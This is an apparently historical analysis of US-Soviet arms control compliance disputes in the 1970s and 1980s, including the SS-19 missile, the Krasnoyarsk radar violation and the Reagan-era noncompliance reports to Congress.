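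The SS-19 complaint failed because the two sides had never agreed on the rule the Americans wanted to enforce. Article II of the Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from adding to its SS-9s, very large missiles that could carry much heavier payloads. But the agreement did not define a heavy missile. American negotiators had asked for a limit on missile volume, and the Soviets had refused.

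On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore made a unilateral statement that the United States would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service. That missile was the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, according to the Heritage Foundation. The SS-19, which began replacing it, had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, roughly 45 per cent more.

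The two sides had agreed on a limit for silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This restricted missile size less than it might seem. A cylinder's volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

- If only the depth grows by 15 per cent, the volume grows by 15 per cent.
- If only the diameter grows by 15 per cent, the volume grows by about 32 per cent (1.15² = 1.32).
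- If both grow by 15 per cent, the volume grows by about 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52).

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the rule allowed only one dimension to grow by the full 15 per cent. Even on that reading, the rule limited the size of the silo, not how much of it the missile filled. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged any silo beyond the limit. Graybeal said the rule was meant to stop the Soviets from putting an SS-9 in an SS-11 silo, and did so, but "no one should have dreamed that it solved" the problem of the SS-19.

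Senator Charles Percy asked why the United States had made a unilateral statement that it knew the Soviets would ignore. Graybeal replied that the statement was unilateral because the Soviets already knew how big their new missile, the SS-19, would be and would not agree to ban it. The United States raised the SS-19 in the commission in early 1975, nearly two years after testing began. It complained that the missile was inconsistent with the statement, but did not claim that it violated the agreement.

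The commission could do little with such a complaint, because the Soviets had no breach to correct and no unclear fact to explain. The commissioners could have discussed a new definition, but the Soviets had refused one in 1972 and had even less reason to accept one that would ban a missile they were deploying. The two sides stopped discussing the issue in the commission and left it to the SALT II negotiators. Graybeal supported this because he thought a country that negotiates the same issue in two places is likely to "buy the same horse twice", making concessions in both places for the same result.

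The result was close to what the Soviets had wanted all along. SALT II separated light missiles from heavy ones by their launch weight and the weight they could carry, but it set the upper limit for new light missiles at the SS-19, which the Americans had wanted to classify as heavy.

Senator Glenn complained that the United States was repeating its mistake. It had stated the limits as 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of payload, and the Soviets had again said nothing. McCrory pointed out that the United States had said it would use these figures for its own new missile, not that they described the SS-19. In any case, SALT II never took effect.

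### What unilateral statements could do

The SS-19 made senators suspicious of all unilateral statements, but Graybeal thought each had to be judged separately. The one about heavy missiles had no effect, and the one about radars may have given the Soviets an argument in their defence. In a third, the United States said that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the aims of the Interim Agreement. The Soviets tested a mobile ICBM, the SS-16, and Graybeal thought the statement might have discouraged them from deploying it. Glenn cited a magazine report that they had deployed 40, but the State Department did not believe they had deployed any ICBM in mobile form.

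Senator Jacob Javits suggested that a government could announce its own plans, such as sharing nuclear information with its European allies, before the other side ratified the treaty. Buchheim and Graybeal agreed that this could help, because the other side could not later claim surprise. But Graybeal warned senators not to treat Soviet silence as agreement.

Such statements could also mislead people at home. When Graybeal went to Congress about the SS-19, someone told him that the missile violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it broke no rule. Some official explanations in 1972 had suggested that the unilateral statement limited the size of new missiles. Muskie saw that any administration would be tempted to use these statements to win a few more votes in the Senate. Later disappointment could then look like Soviet cheating.

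### The argument over the record

Buchheim defended the commission's record in a written answer to Percy. He wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or later information had allayed American concerns. He added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

Most of the American questions were resolved. The Soviets stopped the radar activity, removed the net and cleared the backlog of launchers, and new information settled the question of the silos. But they went on deploying the SS-19, and better intelligence only confirmed how large it was.

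The Kamchatka radar does not fit Buchheim's description either. Article IV of the ABM Treaty allowed test radars only at existing or agreed test ranges. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviets a list of ranges that left out Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected the list. When the new radar appeared in 1975, the Soviets said that Kamchatka had been a test range all along, which was plausible because there was an older ABM radar there.

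The United States accepted Kamchatka as a test range but used the discussion to get a clearer rule. The Soviets confirmed that their only ABM test ranges were at Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, and the commission clarified how either side could establish another. The Soviets kept the new radar, but they could no longer leave it unclear which of their sites counted as test ranges.

It is harder to know whether the Soviets were satisfied with the answers. The State Department said that it "believed" it had removed their concern about the Shemya radar and that photographs had "apparently" resolved the one about Malmstrom. It said only that the Soviets had "taken note" of the explanation for the two new early-warning radars.

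The complaint about old Atlas and Titan launchers shows how unsure the Americans were of Soviet motives. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised it partly to offset American complaints about them. The United States had retired all 177 launchers by the end of 1966 and sold some to private owners. A Soviet official could look up the sales in county records or drive out to see the sites. Buchheim was more sympathetic to the complaint. He said that some of the launchers were still largely intact, and that Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys". The United States had not destroyed its launchers as thoroughly as it now expected the Soviets to destroy theirs.

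Critics outside the administration judged Soviet conduct much more harshly. In a *Reader's Digest* article of December 1977, Laird wrote that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly and indeed contemptuously" violated its commitments. The conservative activist Schlafly repeated his charges in a column, *SALT II and Lead Times*, including the charge that officials had suppressed or played down the evidence. Garn (1979), a Republican senator from Utah, made the same accusation in the title of *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report of the time, the Carter administration sent the Senate an 18-page defence of the record.

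Graybeal thought Laird's December article had "stretched the facts considerably", though he found a later one more straightforward. Buchheim said such articles overdid the accusations. Neither man was neutral, since each had run the American side of the commission and Buchheim served an administration that was trying to get SALT II through the Senate. But both knew the classified evidence, and Graybeal was willing to criticise the Soviets where he thought they deserved it.

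Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a violation. Both sides of the American debate accepted that an SA-5 radar had probably tracked missiles, but they disagreed about why. They also agreed on the size of the SS-19, but some critics gave weight to the unilateral American statement on missile size. The Heritage Foundation counted 64 modern Soviet missile submarines when the limit was 62. The administration replied that the extra boats did not count yet because they had not started sea trials. On these points Graybeal and Buchheim had the better case, because the Soviet Union was bound only by what it had agreed to. The critics could still reasonably ask whether an agreement with such large gaps was worth having.

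Laird's charge about mobile missile defences also depended partly on the definition of "mobile". The ABM Treaty banned mobile ABM systems and their components, and Laird said the Soviets had tested a mobile radar. Stoertz described the equipment as "rapidly deployable". The Soviets could install a single site of the new type in about six months, whereas the system around Moscow had taken seven to nine years to complete. According to the State Department, the new system was not mobile, because some of its radars needed concrete foundations and the system was hard to move or hide.

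Stoertz thought the Soviets wanted to be able to expand their defences quickly if either side left the treaty. Americans had reason to worry about this even if the radar was legal. Percy asked whether the United States had raised it in the commission. Graybeal said it had not done so during his time there, and Buchheim said it had not come up since.

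## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States told the Soviet Union that year that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials denied this for six years before their foreign minister admitted it. Most of the compliance questions the United States raised in the 1970s had ended when the Soviets stopped an activity or gave a believable explanation. This time the explanation was false, and correcting the violation meant tearing down a station that had cost many millions of roubles.

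### The siting rule and the space-tracking exemption

The station was a large phased-array radar, which has a fixed, flat face covered with small antennas. It steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna like an ordinary radar, so it can follow many objects at once. A powerful one can warn of a missile attack. It can also support a missile defence by calculating where each warhead is heading and assigning interceptors to it, which is called battle management.

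The negotiators of 1972 worried that one side might prepare a defence of its whole country and then abandon the treaty. Large radars were among the slowest parts of such a defence to build, and satellites could detect them years before they worked. US Secretary of State George Shultz called the treaty's limits on these radars "a sort of insurance policy" in a September 1988 meeting with Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

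This was the reason for the rule in Article VI that new early-warning radars stand on the edge of the country and face outward. Agreed Statement F restricted large phased-array radars in general. It applied when a radar's power in watts, multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres, exceeded three million. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains the American instructions for a treaty review in August 1988, lists the five permitted uses:

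- missile defence, inside a permitted area;
- missile defence tests, at an agreed test range;
- early warning, as Article VI allowed;
- tracking objects in outer space;
- national technical means of verification.

A satellite photograph could show whether a radar stood at a test range or on the border. The exemptions for space tracking and verification were harder to police because they depended on the radar's intended use. A space-tracking radar could stand anywhere and face in any direction, and a radar that can track satellites can often track warheads too. The two sides had set no technical test for distinguishing a space-tracking radar from one meant to track warheads. In September 1988 the American arms control delegation in Geneva told Washington that this omission had given the Soviets their "cover story" (State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks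 in Geneva*).

### The first exchange in the commission

The fullest account of what the commissioners told each other comes from a secret government report that administration sources leaked to the *Washington Times*, which Gertz (1985) described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the rule on early-warning radars. He asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides had settled the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless".

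Starodubov said the radar would track objects in space, particularly the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk. He said it would also help verify that both countries kept their obligations in space. This explanation was specific enough for American analysts to compare with the radar's position and design.

The nearest border, with Mongolia, was more than 700 kilometres from the site, and the radar faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. From there it could not observe the spacecraft entering orbit or landing. It might occasionally detect some satellites in medium and high orbits, but other Soviet radars were better suited to that. It also could not follow the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, so it would have been poor at monitoring American activity in space.

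The design also pointed to early warning. The builders had angled the radar's face to watch the horizon at long range, as an early-warning radar must, rather than the sky above. The Soviets replied that the beam could point at a different elevation from the face. A phased-array radar can do that, but they did not explain why they had chosen an angle suited to early warning. The radar also closely resembled others that the Soviets had themselves identified as early-warning radars, and it filled the last gap in their coverage.

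Photographs could therefore show that the radar was badly suited to tracking spacecraft, but not whether the Soviets wanted it only for early warning or for battle management as well. The United States conceded in its 1988 instructions that comparing radars by their visible features gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about which ones were for missile defence. The charge of violation did not depend on the radar's purpose, because even an early-warning radar was illegal on that site, but the purpose did affect how worried the United States ought to be.

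At first, some American supporters of arms control were not convinced that the radar was a violation. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that the dispute depended on how one interpreted Soviet intent. By January 1986 many experts who criticised President Ronald Reagan's arms control policy agreed that the radar was a violation, according to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986).

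The commission's privacy rule did little to keep the dispute quiet. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) came out on 5 August, within weeks of the detection, and accused the Reagan administration of staying silent about new evidence of a violation. The administration made its first public charge in 1984. Governments could still cite confidentiality when asked about the commission itself. In December 1986 a British minister told the House of Lords that the commission's proceedings were confidential, but added that the Americans had raised the radar with the Soviets "on various occasions" and had received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986).

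### Why the Soviets built it there, and who knew

Soviet planners apparently chose the site to save money. *The Big Five* (1995), by the former Soviet arms control experts Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, describes the decision in a passage that the American analyst Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). To cover the north-eastern approaches legally, the Soviet Union would have had to build somewhere like Norilsk, in the Arctic, where brutal weather and the absence of infrastructure would have made construction much harder than at Krasnoyarsk.

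After a long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov (not the commissioner of the 1970s), and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. Savelyev and Detinov called the economic argument "the determining factor" and said that no one at the time could have imagined the political trouble that followed.

The CIA had reached much the same conclusion by June 1986. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010) says an internal CIA report found that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The report was classified until 2000, so people outside the government could not use it during the dispute.

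At least some Soviet officials knew that the site was illegal. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note of 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He also recorded that the Americans disputed the Soviets' numerous explanations about space. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the note in translation. About seventeen months before Katayev's note, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had assured a group of American scientists that his country "unswervingly observes" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty*.

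### The visit of September 1987

In early September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had been campaigning to open secret military sites, took several members of the US Congress, an American scientist and some journalists to see the radar. Hoffman reports that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and that no one tried to stop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way for the Soviets to acknowledge a mistake without admitting it.

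The visitors saw an unfinished phased-array radar. Shultz later told Shevardnadze that their photographs "confirmed what we already knew". Allowing the visit could not clear the Soviets, because the violation was the radar's location and orientation, which American satellites had already shown.

A smaller dispute ran into the same difficulty. The Soviets had moved two types of ABM radar from a test range to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. American officials visited the plant in December 1987 and still called the move a violation, because the treaty did not allow those radars there for any purpose. Shevardnadze invited them to return for up to two weeks. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, answered that the problem was the equipment's location, and that the Soviets should destroy it or return it to a test range.

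On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would halt construction at Krasnoyarsk for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantling.

A month later six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, discussed what else to offer. Their paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), proposed extending the halt if the United States took similar measures at a radar it was building in Britain. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviets wanted this promise because Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a large research programme on missile defence, might lead the United States to leave the treaty.

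The six officials wanted to keep the other American accusations out of the coming summit and leave them to the Standing Consultative Commission. By then the Soviet leaders were handling Krasnoyarsk themselves and sending the commission whatever they did not want to discuss.

### The counter-charge over Thule and Fylingdales

The main Soviet counter-charge was that new American radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, violated the treaty because they were outside American territory. The United States was replacing its old early-warning radars at both sites with large phased-array radars. By November 1987 the new radar at Thule was operating and work had begun at Fylingdales.

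The Americans based their defence on the date of the treaty. Article VI barred each side from deploying early-warning radars "in the future" except on its own borders, and both stations already existed in 1972. In its instructions, the State Department argued that the treaty protected the sites themselves, not only the equipment on them in 1972, and that replacing an old radar with a modern one was therefore not a new deployment. The Americans also pointed out that the Soviets had claimed the same right to modernise their own early-warning radars.

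Viktor Karpov, the former deputy commissioner who now ran arms control at the Soviet Foreign Ministry, replied to Shultz that the two stations had five radars in 1972, none of them a phased array. The new ones far exceeded the limit of three million. He said the United States could have built them legally in Connecticut or Washington, but not at Thule or Fylingdales. His argument was good, because Agreed Statement F restricted large phased-array radars as such, and it was a stretch to say that installing the first one at a site did not count as deploying it.

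The two cases were still not equivalent. The United States was upgrading stations both sides had known about when they signed the treaty, and it defended the work with an arguable reading of the text. The Soviet Union had built its radar on a new site deep in its interior and given a false account of its purpose. The American stations, in Greenland and England, were also far from most of the territory an American missile defence would have had to protect.

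Shevardnadze asked to send experts to Thule and promised to drop the issue if they found no violation. Shultz did not agree and told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant that both sides knew the Americans were modernising the radar and disagreed only about whether the treaty allowed it. That was true, but the remark was awkward because the United States had spent five years rejecting the Soviet government's own assurances.

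### The 1988 review and the threat to declare a material breach

The two sides had to review the ABM Treaty every five years, and the third review was due by October 1988. Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to use the review to declare the radar a material breach. In July, Colin Powell gave the President the arguments for and against in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*.

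Most officials thought the radar met the legal definition of a material breach, which is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The completed construction had used up some of the warning time the siting rule was meant to give. Those who favoured declaring a breach said it was the only honest course. They asked what anyone could expect of a later president in a less clear case if Reagan would not act on so clear a violation. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan urging him to make the declaration.

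Some opponents thought the facts did not justify declaring a breach. The United States had known about the radar for years, and there was some evidence that the Soviets had stopped work. Others accepted the legal case but objected that a declaration normally came with a response, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. They feared that if Reagan declared a breach and did nothing, he would look weak. He might also provoke Congress into passing laws to keep the United States inside the treaty.

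Reagan approved a threat instead. His delegation would tell the Soviets that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach if they did not agree to dismantle the radar. It would also specify that dismantling meant demolishing the transmitter and receiver buildings and blowing up their foundations. The United States would conclude no new strategic arms agreement until the Soviets removed the radar.

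The review took place in Geneva from 24 to 31 August. The two delegations criticised each other in the formal sessions, but Karpov made his offers in private to William Burns, who led the American side. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review, Karpov told Burns over lunch on the first day that the Soviets recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He proposed fitting baffles to restrict its beam to space tracking and letting American inspectors confirm the change. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said the Soviets might have to destroy the radar. At another lunch three days later, he asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way.

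By 30 August Karpov had retreated. He told Burns that he had no instructions authorising the radar's destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. Washington told Burns to refuse, because leaving the radar in place would not restore the lost warning time.

The review ended without a joint statement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) made the American threat public. It also disclosed that for more than five years, in the commission and through other channels, the United States had been urging the Soviets to dismantle the radar.

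Reagan never carried out the threat. Two days before he left office in January 1989, he wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the finding to a material breach, according to a later State Department *Editorial Note*.

### From a space centre to an admission

In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze urged the idea on Shultz "with some emotion", as the American notetakers put it, and asked why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use. Shultz asked whether the phased array would remain, since the Soviets could then easily convert the centre back. He was willing to discuss a plan to replace the array with something else. Karpov mentioned replacing the transmitter's antenna with a dish, which would have removed any worry about early warning.

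An ad hoc group of experts then met to hear the Soviet proposals in detail. Burns told Karpov during the talks that the Soviets had so far presented only the "most uninteresting end" of the possible solutions, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*.

A year later the Soviets gave way. At a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, Shevardnadze told the new US Secretary of State, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar, that the Soviet Union had built it at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money, and that it would be dismantled. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

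Shevardnadze also told parliament that the leaders had taken some time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, which implied that the military had misled them. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the paper of November 1987. But that paper put the word "violations" in quotation marks and did not concede the charge. His signature shows that he was prepared to trade the radar away, but it does not show that he knew the radar was illegal.

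Even if the military misled Shevardnadze at first, he had probably known the truth for at least a year before he spoke. Katayev had told his superiors the truth by the end of 1986, and Karpov, who worked in Shevardnadze's own ministry, conceded in August 1988 that the location was wrong.

The station never operated. Hafemeister writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that there was a plan to convert it into a furniture factory. If that meant reusing the original buildings, the plan fell short of the demolition the United States had demanded in 1988.

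### How much the radar mattered militarily

The twenty senators warned Reagan that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the twelve radars the United States had planned in 1969 for a nationwide missile defence. It stood near important Soviet missile bases. The Soviets had given up at least six minutes of warning by building it inland, which suggested to the senators that the Soviets wanted it for battle management.

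The last point is weaker than it looks, because Savelyev and Detinov give an ordinary reason for giving up six minutes of warning, even though that makes little sense if a government cares only about performance. The radar's angle towards the horizon also fitted early warning.

American intelligence officials were more cautious than the senators. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA officer responsible for strategic weapons, told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then direct interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defence. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that large phased-array radars were fixed and vulnerable to direct attack, and that nuclear explosions might disrupt their signals. His analysts disagreed about how useful the Krasnoyarsk radar would be for battle management. Hafemeister,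 who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged the radar a clear violation but militarily insignificant for shooting down American missiles.

The unfinished radar would not have protected the Soviet Union by itself. An attacker could easily have destroyed it, and a national defence would also have needed far more than the hundred interceptors the treaty allowed, and a way to guide them. The radar did more damage to the treaty, because if a government could build a large radar inland and call it a space-tracking station, the siting rule would give much less warning of a national defence. This was a good reason to insist that the Soviet Union remove it.

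### What the commission contributed

The commission failed by the usual test of a complaints body. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988), which Graybeal, the former commissioner, co-wrote while the dispute was still going on, listed the radar among the problems that the commission had not satisfactorily resolved.

Some critics blamed Washington. A former official of the US arms control agency wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had ordered Ellis to use the commission only to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to discuss doubtful practices with them. Weinberger called the process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Everard concluded in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission's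 role shrank during Reagan's first term, and that press allegations of cheating made useful discussion harder.

The instructions for the 1988 review support part of this complaint. They told the delegation to avoid technical discussions and to ask the Soviets only about correcting their violations. They also argued that the commission did not need a second session that year, although the 1972 memorandum called for at least two a year. If the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar, the Americans might offer an autumn session to clear up other complaints.

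But the commission was still doing some work. In 1983 Ellis had answered the Soviet explanation point by point. In June 1985 the two sides reached a common understanding about operating air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time. That August *Science* ran an article titled "Agreement Breathes New Life into SCC", which Graybeal and Krepon cite.

A friendlier American approach probably would not have settled the Krasnoyarsk case. In the 1970s the Soviets could take down a net or switch off a radar without admitting anything, but they could not quietly remove a station of this size, and their commissioner had already given a false account of it. Karpov's request that the Americans not humiliate his government shows that privacy was still useful, but by then he was asking Burns over lunch rather than going through the commission.

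The commission contributed more at the start, when it gave the Americans a place to demand an explanation and Starodubov gave one detailed enough for them to disprove. But from 1985 Shultz and later Reagan also raised the radar directly with Soviet leaders, so the issue would probably have stayed under discussion even without the commission.

Gorbachev's rise to power mattered more, though it was not enough by itself. He took office in March 1985, denied any violation that July, and spent much of the next four years trying to get something in return for the radar. But he also wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and the Americans would not conclude one while the radar stood. Ellis and his successors in the commission had nothing comparable to offer. When Shevardnadze defended dismantling the station to the Soviet parliament in 1989, he described it as "opening the way" to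 the new agreement.

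## Public noncompliance reports and the private channel

The Krasnoyarsk dispute became public within weeks. By the mid-1980s the US government was publishing many of its other complaints about Soviet compliance in reports to Congress, often while the two commissioners were still discussing them in Geneva. In the 1970s it had usually kept such complaints private, and the press had learned of them through leaks.

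### From leaks to an official paper

Before the commission's special session in early 1975, several widely read American publications ran articles about the Soviet violations that the United States was supposedly about to raise. According to the State Department's 1979 report, printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the writers tended to treat the violations as established and cited what they took to be accurate intelligence. The Soviets complained and seemed to worry most about articles that appeared to have official approval. The Americans discussed how to limit such speculation, but said they had to keep the public informed.

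In February 1978 the Carter administration published its own account. President Carter was negotiating SALT II, which would need Senate approval, and he wanted to answer Laird's charges of Soviet cheating. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent the Foreign Relations Committee a paper conceding that the Soviets had taken full advantage of the loopholes in the 1972 agreements. But he found no clear-cut violation, according to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*. He also described Soviet complaints about American conduct. The State Department put its case to the public in a 14-page pamphlet, *SALT one, compliance* (1978).

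The Soviets protested in March even though Vance had largely cleared them, which suggests that they objected to publication itself. The Americans explained why they thought the public needed the information. By July 1979 the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again.

The paper changed few minds in the United States. Senator John Culver, who supported SALT, said the paper should end attempts to undermine arms control. An aide to a prominent sceptic called it "a real whitewash".

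Still, senators needed something they could show voters. Percy recalled taking an earlier article by Laird to Moscow, handing it to Brezhnev and asking for a reply the senators could print beside it. The Soviets supplied one. In 1979 Percy told Buchheim and Graybeal that confidentiality left senators to form their own judgment and then "try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

### Congress asks for reports

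The next official reports accused the Soviet Union of noncompliance. In the Arms Control and Disarmament Act for fiscal year 1984, Congress required the President to report on Soviet "compliance or noncompliance" with existing agreements. It did not require a report on American compliance.

Reagan replied on 23 January 1984 with findings on seven matters (Reagan Library, 1984). Four were within the commission's remit: the Krasnoyarsk radar, coded signals from missile tests, and two missiles, the SS-16 and the SS-25. The commission did not handle the agreements covering the other three: chemical and biological weapons, notice of a military exercise, and the size of nuclear tests. An interagency Arms Control Verification Committee, led by Reagan's national security adviser, had reviewed the evidence.

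An independent panel, the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, wrote a study of Soviet compliance since 1958. Reagan held on to it for ten months, saying he had not had time to study it, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. He was running for re-election and had adopted a more conciliatory tone. Congress amended the defence bill for fiscal year 1985 to require the administration to release the study and submit further reports, as he acknowledged in his letter of 10 October 1984 (Reagan Library (1984)). He sent the study to Congress without endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, a research and lobbying group, dismissed its findings as "largely stale claims".

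Reagan reported again in February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). He said his next report, in December, answered requests in Public Law 99-145 (Reagan, 1985). By 1992, Section 52 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required an annual report, known as the Pell report, according to Hafemeister. The United States also published its 2014 and 2023 findings against Russia in reports to Congress.

Congress received more information than the public did. In February 1985, Reagan said he was keeping some issues out of the public version while officials reviewed them, and promised to brief Congress. Two years later, he set a firmer rule in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which limited the public report to issues the United States had already raised with the Soviet Union. The Soviets could therefore expect to hear a complaint privately before it was published.

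### How sure, and how binding

The reports graded each charge by how certain the administration was. The table follows the main charges through the 1984 and 1985 messages and the 1987 directive.

| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 | Early 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| Coded missile-test signals | Violation | Violation | Omitted from formal findings |
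| SS-25 as a second new type of missile | Probable violation | Violation | Omitted from formal findings |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Probable violation | Omitted from formal findings |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation, under review |
| Testing air-defence and ABM equipment together | Not covered | Probable violation | Probable violation |
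| Mobile ABM components | Not covered | Evidence ambiguous | Potential violation |
| Reuse of dismantled missile sites | Not covered | In compliance | Omitted from formal findings |

The grades did not show how binding the broken commitment was. SALT II is the main example. While ratification was pending, international law required both signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. After the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify, both countries had, by the US account, only a political commitment to respect the limits. Any later "violation" that the United States alleged was therefore a breach of that political commitment.

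A finding did not have to concern anything of military importance either. FAS's copy of *NSDD 202*, the directive behind the December 1985 report, gives the administration's reasons for pursuing small violations: they could become precedents for more threatening ones, and several together might matter even if none did alone. These are sensible reasons to raise a small violation, but weaker reasons to give it as much prominence as a large one.

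The wording of the charge about Soviet nuclear tests obscured considerable disagreement over their size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground explosions above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, which also depend on the rock beneath the test site, so they had to correct for the difference in rock between Nevada, where they could check their estimates, and the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes that the correction then in use was much too small, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were.

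Six agencies considered the evidence that year and split three to three. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think it likely that the Soviets had broken the limit, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. Reagan broke the tie by keeping the charge of a "likely" violation. In 1988 direct measurements at Semipalatinsk supported the larger correction, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge.

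Hafemeister believes politics influenced the 1987 decision, because the charge relieved pressure on the United States to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. His department turned out to be right, so his view of its opponents' motives calls for some caution. But Reagan had admitted from the start that the evidence was ambiguous, and an even split still did not justify the word "likely".

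### The SS-25 and the coded signals

SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their one new type. The United States then saw them testing the SS-25 and charged that it was a second new type.

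The Soviets replied that the SS-25 was not a new type. But a different rule applied to existing types of single-warhead missile. The reentry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This was meant to prevent a missile's owner from quickly adding a second warhead. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 400 kilograms would have 600 kilograms to spare, which might be enough for another warhead.

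The administration therefore argued that the Soviets were in breach even if the SS-25 was an existing type, because its reentry vehicle was too light. If it was new, they had exceeded their allowance of one new type. The claim about the reentry vehicle relied on the only test for which the Americans had data.

That shortage of data made the complaint about encryption more serious. SALT II let both sides encrypt the radio signals from missile tests unless this impeded verification. In the 1970s the State Department had judged that Soviet encryption did not yet impede verification of the Interim Agreement. By January 1984 Reagan had concluded that it did impede verification of SALT II, citing the SS-25 as an example. His 1987 directive described the encryption of ballistic missile signals as "almost total".

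By January 1984 the Americans had raised all seven matters with the Soviets, through both the commission and diplomatic messages, and had asked them to stop, but the Soviets did not. A year later Reagan changed the charge about a second new type from probable to certain. In October 1985 Weinberger announced that the Soviets had deployed the SS-25 and called it "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. When newspapers obtained details of the December report before Congress received it, the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*).

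This dispute was particularly hard to resolve through the private channel. To show that coding impeded verification, the Americans might have had to say which signals they needed, and Graybeal had warned in 1979 against revealing that. The Soviets could have left the relevant signals uncoded, but if the American figures were right, this would only have helped prove the charge. Withdrawing the SS-25 would have meant giving up a new missile.

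The Soviets kept the missile, and after the United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986, the rule about reentry vehicles no longer restrained either side. The following year, Reagan's directive predicted tests of a new version of the SS-25 that might carry several warheads, which the rule had been written to prevent. According to Hafemeister, the President's March 1993 report still listed the missile as a violation.

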